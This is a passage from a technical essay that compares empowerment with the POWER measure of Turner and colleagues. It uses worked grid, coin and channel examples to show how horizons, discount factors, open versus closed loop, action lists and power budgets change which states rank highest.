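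The tie arises because the goals have distant deadlines. If the agent has time to reach any target from anywhere, its starting point makes no difference. For the same reason, differences in POWER between states shrink as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between b and c, the states' POWER differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the POWER of neighbouring tiles differs by at most 0.01.

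In a periodic world, the scores may never settle. Suppose the robot on the nine-tile floor has to move to a neighbouring tile at every step and can neither stay put nor walk into a wall. If the tiles are coloured like a chessboard, with the centre and corners black and the four side tiles white, every step changes the colour under the robot. From the second step on, a robot that started at the centre can be on any of the five black tiles after an even number of steps and any of the four white tiles after an odd number. For a robot that started on a side tile, the reverse is true. The centre's empowerment is therefore 2.32 bits after an even number of steps and 2.00 bits after an odd number, the side tile's is the opposite, and their order reverses with every further step.

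Turner and colleagues raised this objection in an appendix to a 2020 version of their paper. They drew a state whose empowerment depends on whether n is even, so it has no limit as n goes to infinity. POWER doesn't have this problem, because it varies continuously with γ all the way to 1. In that limit it depends only on the best average reward the agent can collect by repeating a loop. The agent can reach the same loops from every tile of the chessboard floor, so all the tiles have equal POWER. Averaging empowerment over many horizons would also stop the alternation, but the tiles would again tie, at 2.16 bits each.

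A long horizon produces a lasting ranking of states only if some moves are irreversible. A and B are an example, since the agent can end up in four rooms from A and eight from B, however long it waits. But ranking B first is right only for goals that depend on where the agent ends up permanently. An agent that has to be in a particular room at the next step would still be better off in A, provided each room is equally likely to be the required one.

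### Control over the path

Most work on empowerment reads the outcome once, after the last action. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) simulates an agent that can rearrange a world of blocks, and scores only how its action sequences could affect its final location. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses the capacity between a sequence of control signals and the state T steps later. This *endpoint* form suits goals such as "be in the red room at step 2", but leaves out what happens on the way.

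Another example from Turner and colleagues shows the omission. Two buildings each have two black rooms, which the agent can enter at step 1, and two red rooms, where it remains from step 2 onward. In the linked building, each black room leads only to the red room on the same side. In the crossed building, each black room leads to both red rooms. The agent has two possible outcomes at every step in either building, so its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon. Yet if the left black room and the right red room each have a reward, an agent in the crossed building can collect both, while an agent in the linked building can collect only one.

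A natural fix is to treat the whole path as the outcome, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do. Turner and colleagues mention a version of this but still consider POWER better suited to the problem. In a deterministic world, empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of possible paths. There are 2 possible paths in the linked building and 4 in the crossed one. The matching goals are spread evenly over paths, such as "left black room, then right red room".

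But counting paths can also give them too much weight. Suppose an agent in one state can enter either of two rooms and move freely between them, while in another state it can enter any of three rooms but can't leave the one it enters. Over three steps, the first state allows eight paths and the second only three, even though the second offers more rooms.

| Layout | Endpoint empowerment, 3 steps | Path empowerment, 3 steps | POWER at γ = 1/2, independent uniform rewards |
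|---|---|---|---|
| Linked building | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0.617 |
| Crossed building | 1.00 bit | 2.00 bits | 0.667 |
| Two rooms, free movement | 1.00 bit | 3.00 bits | 0.667 |
| Three rooms, no way out | 1.58 bits | 1.58 bits | 0.750 |

The ranking of the two-room and three-room states reverses when the outcome changes from the endpoint to the path. POWER ranks them as the endpoint form does, because when rewards attach to rooms, an agent can't do better than to choose the best available room and stay there. Turner and colleagues give the example that if chocolate and bananas each have a fixed value, taking half of each is never strictly the best choice. Most of the eight paths are therefore useless for the goals POWER considers. They matter only to an agent with a goal about the sequence, such as a guard who has to visit the two rooms in a prescribed order.

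On the linked and crossed buildings, however, POWER agrees with the path form. POWER's goals fall between the two kinds of empowerment because they depend on every step, but only through a sum of rewards for single states. Neither the endpoint form nor the path form gives the same order as POWER across the whole table.

Reading the path also brings back the problem of very long horizons. Salge and colleagues note that if the sensor records every past action, every action sequence has its own outcome. All states get the same score again, this time because the agent can tell every sequence apart.

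### Spreading the weight over several horizons

Instead of picking one horizon, Schneider and colleagues add up many of them, with smaller weights for longer ones:

E_λ(s) = E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + …

The sum runs to the end of an episode, and λ lies between 0 and 1. This is meant to avoid the need to tune n for each environment.

The one-step term is 1 bit higher for A than for B, the two-step terms are equal, and every later term is 1 bit higher for B. If the sum goes on forever, A's lead is 1 − λ²/(1 − λ), which is positive for λ below about 0.618 and negative above it. If the sum stops after three steps, A's lead is 1 − λ², so A stays ahead for every λ below 1. The order therefore still depends on two choices, the value of λ and the length of the episode.

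The corresponding goals have random deadlines, which the agent learns before it acts. Each step is λ times as likely to be the deadline as the step before it. With Gumbel rewards, which reproduce empowerment's values in deterministic worlds, the agent's average reward ranks states exactly as discounted empowerment does. Raising λ moves weight from early deadlines to late ones.

In the version that Ji and colleagues use, the agent doesn't know in advance when the outcome will be read. A single source distribution over skills has to serve every stopping time, whereas the discounted sum can use a different one for each horizon. This difference has no effect on A and B. Under the stopping-time form, A has 2γ bits and B has γ + γ² + γ³, so B still overtakes A at γ = 0.618. Neither form separates the linked building from the crossed one, because the outcome is still read at one moment at a time.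 Turner and colleagues had considered both repairs and rejected them for this reason.

Discounting may nonetheless be more convenient. Schneider and colleagues first trained agents to seek empowered cells in a grid, then trained them further to reach a given goal cell. They repeated this for every possible goal cell, for a total of 835 runs per learning algorithm tested this way. Agents learned more slowly if the empowerment horizon n had been too short or too long, and the best n depended on the environment. Changing λ made little difference, so they fixed it at 0.95. This is decent evidence that λ needs less tuning than n, but the test gave every cell equal weight as a goal, so it doesn't show how well the same λ would serve an agent whose goals were nearly all close by.

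Sometimes the choice of horizon hardly matters. In *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment*, Karl, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated ball to seek either 10-step empowerment or the sum of one-step empowerment along its route, and it ended up in very similar places under both objectives. With a pendulum, both 5-step and accumulated one-step empowerment peaked when it was balanced upright. A balanced pendulum is easy to push immediately in either direction and can also reach more positions later, so its empowerment is high over both short and long horizons.

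### Two rooms and a door

Doorways are a case where they differ. In one example, two rooms of nine tiles each are joined by a single door tile between the middle tiles of their facing sides, and the robot can step in four directions or stay put.

| Steps | Tiles reachable from the centre of a room | Tiles reachable from the door |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 11 | 15 |
| 4 | 14 | 19 |
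| 5 | 17 | 19 |
| 6 | 19 | 19 |

With a horizon of one or two steps, the centre of a room has more empowerment than the door, because the door has walls on two sides. At three steps the door has more, because the robot can now get well into either room. At six steps they tie. If the robot's target will be one of the 19 tiles, chosen at random, the door is the better place to wait with three to five steps' notice, and the centre of a room is better with only one or two.

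Ji and colleagues found a similar shift with their discounted measure, on eight-by-eight grids with internal walls and an opening. With γ = 0.5, the most empowered cells were at the central door in one grid but in the middle of each side of the room in another. With γ = 0.95, empowerment was high near the door, wherever it was placed. The average stopping time is γ/(1 − γ), so raising γ increased it from 1 step to 19, long enough to cross the grid.

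They also proved a result that helps explain why the agent is drawn to the door. Suppose the agent repeatedly tries to reach some future state from the same starting point. It can pick a new skill at random for each attempt or commit to one skill. Empowerment equals the average reduction, on a logarithmic scale, in the number of attempts it needs when it commits. At a door, committing to "go left" greatly reduces the number of attempts needed to reach any state in the left-hand room. With a small γ, however, most attempts end before the agent gets far into either room, so committing only slightly reduces the number needed.

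Ji and colleagues present the door as an example of a bottleneck, a place that is central because routes between regions pass through it. The grids support this at γ = 0.95, but at γ = 0.5 the most empowered cells in one of the paper's own grids are elsewhere. Describing empowered states as central is therefore incomplete without specifying how far the agent is meant to travel.

### The discount factor in POWER

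POWER involves the same choice. In the 2020 version of their paper, Turner and colleagues give an example with two states, one of which has more POWER only once γ exceeds 2/3. A simple layout produces the same threshold. From the fork, the agent can go straight to either of two dead ends. From the corridor, it must first pass through an intermediate room, and can then choose among three dead ends. With independent uniform rewards,

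POWER of the fork = 2/3

POWER of the corridor = (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

The corridor ranks above the fork only when γ is greater than 2/3. The ranking by empowerment changes in the same way when the horizon grows from one step to two. The fork has 1 bit of empowerment at both horizons, while the corridor goes from 0 bits to 1.58.

The ranking of A and B also reverses under POWER as γ rises. A's POWER is 4/5 for every γ, while B's rises from 2/3 when γ is near 0 to 8/9 when γ is near 1, passing A's at about γ = 0.87. Discounted empowerment already favoured B at a discount of 0.618. The two discounts shift the ranking in the same direction but aren't interchangeable, and Schneider and colleagues warn that their λ only resembles the discount factor of reinforcement learning (training by reward).

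Turner and colleagues nevertheless treat the two settings differently. They call only the horizon arbitrary, and object that empowerment ignores the agent's discount factor. The implied defence of POWER is that γ is a property of the agent, so a measure of the agent's power should reflect that an impatient agent has less use for distant options. This is a fair point about an agent known to maximise discounted reward. Their theorems also treat γ as a variable and state the values for which each result holds, so a reader can see how far a comparison depends on γ.

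It is less clear that real machines have their own discount factor, γ. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls the discount factor "part of the objective" and notes that finite tasks can do without one. If γ is part of the objective, it belongs to the agent as its rewards do, and changing it changes the goal.

Engineers also set γ for reasons unrelated to the agent's patience. *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (2026) uses γ = 0.995 to keep training stable, and acknowledges that this changes the objective. Its system combines a learned policy that looks about 16 hours ahead with a planner that looks one hour ahead, so it is hard to say which is the system's own horizon. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) tunes γ as a training setting while the task, the video game NetHack, stays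 the same. Its agents earned more as γ rose to 0.9995, but performance collapsed at higher values.

*Action-Aligned Latent Planning for Versatile Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) describes a humanoid controller that combines several discounts, with weights that depend on the robot's state and behaviour. The paper converts a discount into an approximate duration by dividing the time between control signals by 1 − γ. At 50 signals a second, γ = 0.8 corresponds to about a tenth of a second and γ = 0.98 to about one second. The duration therefore depends on the control rate as well as on γ. Doubling the rate with the same γ would halve the duration, as it would for an n-step horizon with the same n.

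The empowerment horizon is still arbitrary. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) write that they "informally determined" the shortest horizon that would produce the desired effect in each experiment. If researchers choose the horizon by looking for a particular behaviour, such as a pendulum swinging upright, their idea of success has influenced the ranking, even though the formula contains no reward.

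A horizon can still be as much a part of a machine as a discount factor. Chung and colleagues study controllers that plan T steps ahead, carry out the first action and then plan again. The controllers use the same T to calculate empowerment and to predict how well the robot will do at its task, so the empowerment horizon is the one the robot plans with. But someone has to choose T, because it is an input to the algorithm.

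Turner and colleagues' objection therefore doesn't separate the two measures as sharply as they suggest. POWER does handle time more smoothly, because a small change in γ can't make its scores jump the way empowerment's do between odd and even steps. But if an agent's patience is part of its goal, so is the deadline set by empowerment's horizon. The horizon determines when an outcome matters but not which outcome the agent wants, so on its own it can't favour the north-east corner over the south-west one.

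## Open loop and closed loop: whether the agent may react

When the horizon is longer than one step, things can happen while the agent is still acting. Open-loop empowerment assumes the agent ignores them, while closed-loop empowerment lets it respond. When outcomes are partly random, switching from one to the other can reverse which of two states has higher empowerment.

### Scripts and policies

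Klyubin and his co-authors originally defined empowerment in an open-loop form, in which the channel's input is a fixed sequence of actions. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) compares such a sequence to a script and treats it as one large action.

In the closed-loop form, the input is a skill, which specifies what the agent will do in every situation it might meet along the way:

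closed-loop E(s) = max over skills and p(z) of I(Z; Yₙ)

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) built learning algorithms around this form in *Variational Intrinsic Control*. They call the skills "options", each with a rule for when to stop. A script is a skill that ignores what the agent sees, so closed-loop empowerment can't be lower than open-loop empowerment for the same final reading.

Closed-loop empowerment can be much harder to compute, though. Suppose the nine-tile floor is slippery, so that a step from the centre may end on any of five tiles. There are still only 25 two-step scripts. A reactive plan specifies a first action and a second action for each of the five tiles, so there are 5 × 5⁵ = 15,625 of them.

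### A coin in plain view

In state A, the agent sees a fair coin tossed and then presses 0 or 1. If the coin shows tails, the final bit is the number the agent pressed, and if heads, the other number. In state B there is no coin. The agent chooses 0 or 1 and gets its choice half the time. Otherwise it ends up in the same failure state whichever number it chose. The sensor reads only the final outcome.

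With a script, the agent in A must choose a button before the toss. The final bit is then equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever button the agent presses, so the reading carries no information about the action, and A has 0 bits. In B, the reading fully reveals the choice half the time and reveals nothing the other half, so B has 0.5 bits.

If the agent may react, two skills are enough in A. "Make it 0" means pressing 0 on tails and 1 on heads, and "make it 1" means the opposite. Both always work, so A has 1 bit of empowerment. B still has 0.5 bits, because the agent sees nothing useful before it chooses. Closed loop therefore ranks A above B, reversing the open-loop order.

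The result also depends on when the analyst scores the state. Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, separates *context*, which the agent has before it starts to act, from *feedback*, which arrives while it is acting. If the coin has already landed when the analyst scores the state, the outcome is context. There are then two states, heads and tails, and each has 1 bit of empowerment even in the open-loop form. Capdepuy proved that knowing the starting state never lowers capacity on average. In his example, an agent is equally likely to be at either end of a three-tile corridor. It has 1 bit of one-step empowerment if it knows which end it is at and 0.58 bits if it doesn't.

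### Directed information

Keeping the actions as the channel's input and letting them depend on what the agent sees fails to measure the agent's control, as state A shows. Suppose the agent picks a target bit at random and reacts to the coin so that it always hits the target. Whichever bit it is aiming for, it presses 0 half the time and 1 half the time. The button and the final bit are therefore independent, and their mutual information is zero, although the agent has complete control. No other way of reacting to the coin raises the mutual information above about 0.12 bits.

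Ordinary mutual information can also be too high. Suppose the agent watches a coin and presses the matching button, but the buttons aren't connected to anything. The agent's presses and its readings of the coin share 1 bit, because the coin influenced the agent.

The information theorist James Massey defined a quantity in 1990 that counts only the influence of actions on readings. *Directed information* adds up one term for each step:

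I(A → Y) = Σ over t of I(A₁, …, A_t; Y_t | Y₁, …, Y_{t−1})

Each term measures how much the actions so far reveal about the newest reading, given the earlier readings. With the disconnected button, every term is zero. In state A, the first reading is the coin, which the agent can't affect, so the first term is zero. The second term is 1 bit, because once the coin is known, the button determines the final bit.

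Directed information never exceeds ordinary mutual information, and the two are equal when the agent gets no feedback. Capdepuy used directed information to give a general definition of empowerment that covers feedback, but set feedback aside in the rest of the thesis. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues maximise directed information over every way the agent could react, and treat the whole path as the outcome. Their measure is at least as high as the open-loop and endpoint forms, because those ways of reacting include following a script and the path includes the endpoint.

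### Leaving a trace and getting what you want

If the final reading in state A records the coin as well as the final bit, open-loop empowerment rises from 0 to 1 bit, even though the agent, the buttons and the coin are unchanged. An observer can read the coin, undo any flip and work out which button was pressed. But an agent that acts without seeing the coin still gets the final bit it wants only half the time.

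The agent does control whether the final bit matches the coin (counting heads as 1). If its goal were to make them match, it could succeed every time without looking at the coin. The extra bit of empowerment is real control, but over a relation that few goals would depend on.

| | A, acting blind | A, reacting | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, coin not recorded | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| Empowerment, coin recorded | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
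| Chance of getting a chosen bit | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Average reward, independent uniform rewards for 0, 1 and failure | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.583 |

Once the reading includes the coin, empowerment is the same for an agent that reacts and one that acts blind, even though the reacting agent gets its chosen bit twice as often. Path-based measures always include the coin, so in A they give the same value whether or not the agent may react.

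The blind agent in A and the agent in B have the same chance of getting a chosen bit, but open-loop empowerment without the coin is 0 bits in A and 0.5 bits in B. Aiming for 1 instead of 0 raises the chance of a 1 from zero to one half in B, but leaves it at one half in A. Empowerment measures how much the agent's choice changes the outcome, while attainment measures how often the agent succeeds, including by luck.

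Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly distinguish attaining a goal from revealing it. They measure revealing by how much an observer could learn about the goal from the agent's path, so controls that produce the wrong outcome every time can still reveal the goal perfectly.

### Noisy floors and a windy bridge

The coin is a contrived example, but researchers have found the same reversal on larger grids. Gregor and colleagues built a "dangerous" grid in which a narrow corridor leads to an open square. The square's cells alternate in colour like a chessboard. Only left and right are safe on one colour, and only up and down on the other. A wrong move sends the agent to a trap at the far end of the corridor, where it will probably stay for a long time. A safe move sometimes leaves the agent where it is, so an agent following a script soon loses track of which colour it is on.

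Gregor and colleagues computed open-loop empowerment exactly for scripts of one to six actions. It was low in the square and fell as the scripts got longer, so an agent maximising it would stay in the corridor. An agent that observes its position can cross the square safely, and they argue that it would prefer the centre. They write that its empowerment there grows with the square of the number of steps. Strictly, the number of cells it can reach grows this way, and empowerment is the logarithm of that number.

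They also trained both kinds of agent on ordinary grids where random pushes moved the agent. In 25 steps on a 25-by-25 floor divided into four rooms, the open-loop agent could reliably reach the equivalent of 4.7 different states and the closed-loop agent 45.9. On an open ten-by-ten floor, doubling the number of steps from 10 to 20 raised the open-loop figure only from 3.7 to 4.1, and the closed-loop figure from 12.6 to 15.1.

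These figures come from learned behaviour, so they aren't exact capacities. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) showed that the learning method behind them is biased when outcomes are random and can settle on inferior skills. The gap is still large enough to be convincing, especially since the exact open-loop calculations on the dangerous grid support the same conclusion. Gregor and colleagues conclude that nobody should use open-loop policies, even to measure empowerment. They compare the open-loop agent to someone who plans every step of a walk across a city in advance and then ignores the traffic.

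Tiomkin and colleagues tested a different closed-loop measure, *process empowerment*, on a "windy bridge". A three-step bridge with water on both sides connects a narrow strip on the left to a large open area on the right. The wind sometimes replaces the agent's move with a random one. Open-loop empowerment drops towards the middle of the bridge before rising again, so an agent that always moves to a more empowered cell never crosses. Process empowerment rises steadily from left to right, so it ranks the middle of the bridge above the left bank, the reverse of the open-loop ranking. Without wind the two measures are identical, and the gap between them widens as the wind gets stronger.

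However, process empowerment isn't purely a measure of what the agent can do. Its definition is

process E(s) = max over reactive policies of I(A₁, …, Aₙ, Y₁, …, Yₙ₋₁; Yₙ)

Process empowerment includes the intermediate readings in the input, so it counts their influence on the outcome along with the influence of the actions. If the sensor shows the full state, the formula reduces to H(Yₙ) − H(Yₙ | Yₙ₋₁, Aₙ). Only randomness in the last step lowers the agent's score, and randomness in earlier steps can raise it. Suppose somebody tosses a coin in front of the agent and the final reading repeats the result, whatever the agent does. Process empowerment is 1 bit, twice the figure for state B, but directed information is zero because the agent has no influence.

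Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that process empowerment includes the influence of noise. They suggest that a purer measure would count only the actions, not the intermediate readings, while still letting the actions depend on those readings. They don't yet have an equally convenient algorithm for it. In state A, though, that measure would have the same problem as raw actions and give the agent no more than 0.12 bits. Using skills as the input, as Gregor and colleagues do, avoids both errors.

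Some of the rise in process empowerment across the bridge may therefore come from the wind. Another of their experiments is more informative about goals. A simple controller pushes an agent towards the right-hand end of a hallway, but a horseshoe-shaped obstacle blocks its way. Making the agent also seek open-loop empowerment gets it round the obstacle when there is no noise, but fails once a fifth of its moves are random. Seeking process empowerment still works at that noise level. In this one small simulated task, a score that allows for reactions helps the agent reach a destination it has already been given.

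### Potential and effective empowerment

An agent that is free to react may not know how. Gregor and colleagues argue that a possible action is useless to an agent that can't learn to carry it out. They count only the options an agent knows how to use, and want the agent to head for states where it will have the most control after learning.

Ji and colleagues distinguish *potential* empowerment, the channel capacity, from *effective* empowerment, the information that a particular set of skills conveys when the agent picks among them uniformly at random. At the centre of the nine-tile floor, a robot has 2.32 bits of potential empowerment over one step. If its only skills are "stay" and "go north", its effective empowerment is 1 bit. They compare potential empowerment to standing on a summit with many trails leading down, and effective empowerment to walking down them.

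Most algorithms that learn skills from mutual information maximise the effective kind. Many also fix the distribution over skills in advance, usually making it uniform. Gregor and colleagues did this with 30 options in their first experiment, and found the more general version hard to train. *The Journey is the Reward* (2019) attributes stable learning in later work to a fixed distribution.

Fixing a finite number of skills limits the score. With 30 equally likely skills, no state can score above log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits, so a state with 40 reachable cells can tie with one that has 400. Making the skills equally likely also doesn't guarantee that the outcomes are equally likely. If an agent has three skills but only two reachable outcomes, two of the skills must lead to the same outcome. That outcome then occurs two-thirds of the time, and the score is 0.92 bits instead of 1.

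Even when the number of skills is right, their weights may be wrong. In the Low room, the best source uses the 1/2 end of the dial two-fifths of the time and conveys 0.322 bits, while two equally likely skills convey only 0.311 bits.

This small difference can reverse a close comparison. In a version of state B where the agent gets its choice 31.7 per cent of the time and otherwise fails, the capacity is 0.317 bits, and a uniform choice attains it. The Low room therefore ranks above this version by potential empowerment but below it when both use two equally likely skills. If the dial in the Low room covered a smaller range, the loss from uniform weights would be a larger share of capacity, but never more than about 6 per cent.

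A continuous range of skills removes the problem. If each skill is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent can treat every number below 0.4 as an instruction to use the 1/2 end of the dial and every other number as an instruction to use the 0 end. Ji and colleagues proved that a uniform distribution over a continuous range can imitate any source distribution in this way. The loss therefore comes from having a fixed, finite set of skills and does not reflect which outcomes the agent values.

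### An assumption about ability

POWER is closed loop because it uses optimal policies, so the agent in A looks at the coin before it presses a button. POWER also averages over goals, which open-loop empowerment does not, so comparing the two measures mixes the effects of both differences.

The independent uniform rewards in the table above separate the two changes. A is worth 0.667 and B 0.583 if the agent can react, but A drops to 0.500 and ranks below B if the agent cannot react. The goal distribution is the same in both cases, so the order reverses only because the agent's ability to react changes.

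It would take a strange set of goals to produce the open-loop order for an agent that can react. Let M be the average reward of the better of the two bits and F the average reward of the failure state. Then

value of A = M

value of B = M/2 + F/2

B is worth more only if F is greater than M, so the agent would have to value failure, on average, more than the better of the two bits. No exchangeable distribution has this property, because the better of two outcomes is worth at least as much on average as any single outcome. The substitution claim therefore fails in this setting if the goals have to treat outcomes alike. Choosing open loop stops the agent from reacting to what it observes, and changing its goals reproduces that effect poorly.

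A space probe that carries out a list of commands sent from Earth may have no way to change the list when something unexpected happens. Open-loop empowerment suits machines like this, but a fair comparison would also restrict POWER to policies that ignore new observations. For an agent that can observe and respond, closed-loop empowerment is the right counterpart to POWER.

Closing the loop doesn't make the two measures agree in general. In the Low, Middle and High rooms, the light turns on only once, after the agent has set the dial, so the agent has nothing to react to. Closed-loop empowerment therefore still ranks the Middle room below both of the others, and no goal distribution can produce that ranking.

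## Actions: which are counted, and how continuous ones are limited

Empowerment also depends on which actions the analyst lists and how long each one lasts. When actions and readings are continuous, the limit on force and the level of noise matter too. Some of these settings describe what the agent can do, and others determine how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different. One way to tell which kind a setting is would be to change it while keeping the goals fixed and see whether POWER changes along with empowerment, since a real change in ability should affect both.

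### A gate and a dial

A motor applies a single force between −1 and 1. In one state it drives a gate that responds only to the sign of the force, opening left, opening right or staying shut. In the other state it drives a dial. Full force in either direction jams the dial in the same position, and any smaller force turns it to a position proportional to the force. The sensor reads the exact position of the gate or dial.

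| Forces listed | Gate outcomes | Dial outcomes | Empowerment of gate | Empowerment of dial | Average best reward, gate | Average best reward, dial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 0, 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.58 bits | 1.00 bit | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| The same with −0.5 and 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 1.58 bits | 2.00 bits | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Every tenth from −1 to 1 | 3 | 20 | 1.58 bits | 4.32 bits | 0.750 | 0.952 |

Adding two forces to the list reverses the order. The order also reverses in the last two columns, which use independent uniform rewards, although the goals are the same in every row. If the motor really has only three settings, the short list correctly describes a limited ability, and an agent with evenly spread goals should prefer the gate.

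But if the motor can apply any force and the analyst lists three for convenience, the list has the same effect as a choice of goals. Suppose the target is equally likely to be any of the gate's three positions or the dial's four. An agent that can use all five forces succeeds 3/7 of the time at the gate and 4/7 at the dial. If the two half-force positions are never the target, the figures become 3/5 and 2/5, and the gate ranks first, as it does with the short list. The two approaches match only if no listed action reaches those positions. If one did so from a third state, giving the positions zero weight would lower that state's score too.

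Listing the same action twice does not change the capacity, because the source distribution can give the duplicate zero probability. In an example from *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last to another, and the capacity is still 1 bit. Leaving an action off the list, however, can lower the capacity.

### How long each action lasts

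Changing the length of a step can also reverse a ranking by empowerment, even if the horizon stays the same in seconds. Suppose an agent has two seconds to push or pull either a latch or a lever. The latch opens left if the agent pushes and then pulls, opens right if it pulls and then pushes, and stays shut under a steady force. The lever moves in the direction of the first force and sticks there.

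If the agent can change the force after one second, the latch has three possible outcomes (1.58 bits of empowerment) and the lever has two (1 bit). If each force lasts the full two seconds, the latch always stays shut (0 bits), while the lever still has 1 bit. POWER changes in the same way, because an agent that can't switch from pushing to pulling can't open the latch, whatever its goal.

Researchers often lengthen steps to save computation. The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, so Jung and colleagues held each action constant for several ticks of the simulator. This gave them a longer horizon with the same number of sequences, but left out every sequence with faster changes.

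For linear systems, in which the response is proportional to the action, the step length can be removed. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017) gives an efficient way to calculate the capacity between a continuously varying control signal and a system's future outputs, though the calculation still includes the noise.

### Infinite capacity

The dial's empowerment grows without limit as the list of forces becomes finer. Salge and colleagues explain in their survey that this happens because a real number has infinitely many digits, so a noiseless channel that copies a real number from the action to the sensor can carry infinite information.

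A computer simulation has finite precision, but nearly every action sequence still produces a slightly different sensor reading. Almost all states then have the same empowerment, as they do when the sensor records every past action. Adding noise makes nearby outcomes overlap, so an observer can no longer tell them all apart.

An agent that can push arbitrarily hard can still spread its outcomes so widely that the noise no longer matters. The usual remedy is a *power budget*, P, which limits the average square of the action.

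### The linear Gaussian channel

With one action a and one reading y, the simplest continuous channel is

y = g a + z

where g is the sensitivity of the reading to the action, and z is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance N. Once the action is known, only the noise is uncertain, so

I(A; Y) = h(Y) − h(Z)

where h is the version of entropy for continuous variables. Among all distributions with variance v, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, ½ log₂(2πe v). The variance of Y can be at most g²P + N, and a Gaussian choice of action reaches both limits. Subtracting the entropy of the noise gives

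C = ½ log₂(1 + g²P/N)

The quantity g² is the *power gain*. Quadrupling it has the same effect as quadrupling the budget or dividing the noise variance by four.

A robot usually has several actions and several readings, so g becomes a matrix T. A singular value decomposition rotates the actions and readings into new combinations, so that each combination of actions affects only one combination of readings. With unit noise in every direction, the result is a set of separate channels with power gains G₁, G₂ and so on, which are the squares of the singular values of T. The agent divides its budget among them:

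C = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + GᵢPᵢ), with Σ Pᵢ ≤ P

At the best division, a little extra power adds the same amount of information in every channel that is in use. Setting those marginal gains equal gives

Pᵢ = μ − 1/Gᵢ, or zero if that is negative

where μ is whatever level uses up the budget. This is called *water-filling*, because it resembles pouring water into a vessel with an uneven floor, whose height under channel i is 1/Gᵢ. With power gains of 4 and 1, the floors are at 0.25 and 1. The first 0.75 units of power all go to the stronger channel, and any more is split equally.

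Few real machines are linear, so *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) assumes that the control signal is small enough for the system's response to be nearly proportional to it. Empowerment is then the capacity of a linear Gaussian channel for any time step and any horizon.

### One strong channel or two weak ones

In one state, the agent controls a geared slider that moves two units along a rail for each unit of force, so it has one channel with a power gain of 4. In another, the agent controls a puck that moves one unit across a table for each unit of force in either of two directions, so it has two channels, each with a power gain of 1. The noise variance is 1 in every direction.

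The slider's capacity is ½ log₂(1 + 4P). The puck's budget is split equally, so its capacity is 2 × ½ log₂(1 + P/2), or log₂(1 + P/2). The two are equal when

1 + 4P = (1 + P/2)²

which gives P = 12.

| Power budget | Slider | Puck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 bits | 0.58 bits |
| 4 | 2.04 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 12 | 2.81 bits | 2.81 bits |
| 40 | 3.67 bits | 4.39 bits |

The slider has higher empowerment than the puck below a power budget of 12, and lower empowerment above it. Doubling the power in a single channel adds less than half a bit, so at high power a second direction adds more empowerment than a higher gain.

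Salge and colleagues found this kind of reversal, which they call inversion, on a simulated pendulum. With a small budget, empowerment was high in the upright position and low in the hanging position. As the budget grew, a new ridge of high empowerment appeared around the hanging position, and an empowerment-seeking agent stayed there. They suggest that a strong agent can reach everything relevant from the bottom, so it doesn't have to find a favourable position as a weak agent does.

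The budget describes the agent's ability, and raising it can reverse the order of the slider and the puck for goals that distinguish many separate places, but not for goals of the form "as far that way as possible". Suppose first that the reward is proportional to distance moved along each axis, with an independent Gaussian weight of the same spread for each axis. The agent's best achievable reward then averages 1.60√P with the slider and 1.25√P with the puck, so the slider is better at every budget. Suppose instead that each small patch of rail or table has its own independent reward. If √P is a hard limit on force, the slider covers a length of 4√P and the puck an area of πP, so the puck can reach more patches once the budget is large enough.

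A limit on the average squared force is also a poor model of most motors. If forces are drawn from a Gaussian with variance P, almost one in twenty will exceed 2√P in magnitude, and a motor may be unable to supply that much. Salge and colleagues say they used this limit because it makes the problem tractable, and that hard upper and lower bounds would suit a robot better. At the time, they knew of no direct way to compute the capacity with such bounds for several actions and correlated noise.

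Agents' relative strengths also matter when they compete. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* gives each agent its own power budget and treats the other agents' actions as noise. Two simulated pendulums joined by a tendon developed a dominance hierarchy when their strengths were unequal, and cooperated when their strengths were similar.

### Changing the units

At a budget of 4, the slider has 2.04 bits of empowerment and the puck has 1.58. If the analyst records every position in units half as long, all the readings double, so the power gains rise from 4 to 16 for the slider and from 1 to 4 for the puck. If the analyst also leaves the noise variance at 1, the slider has 3.01 bits and the puck 3.17, so the order reverses even though the machines and forces are the same.

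Converting the noise to the new units as well would restore the original scores. Real sensor noise converts automatically, because an error of one centimetre is also an error of ten millimetres. When the analyst chooses the noise level instead, that choice determines how large a difference must be before it counts.

The relative units of the state variables can also change which state ranks first. Suppose the agent controls only a cart's position in one state and only its speed in another, each with a power gain of 1 and unit noise, so the two states tie. If the analyst doubles the position readings and keeps the noise fixed, the position state has a gain of 4 and ranks first. Doubling the speed readings instead would put the speed state first.

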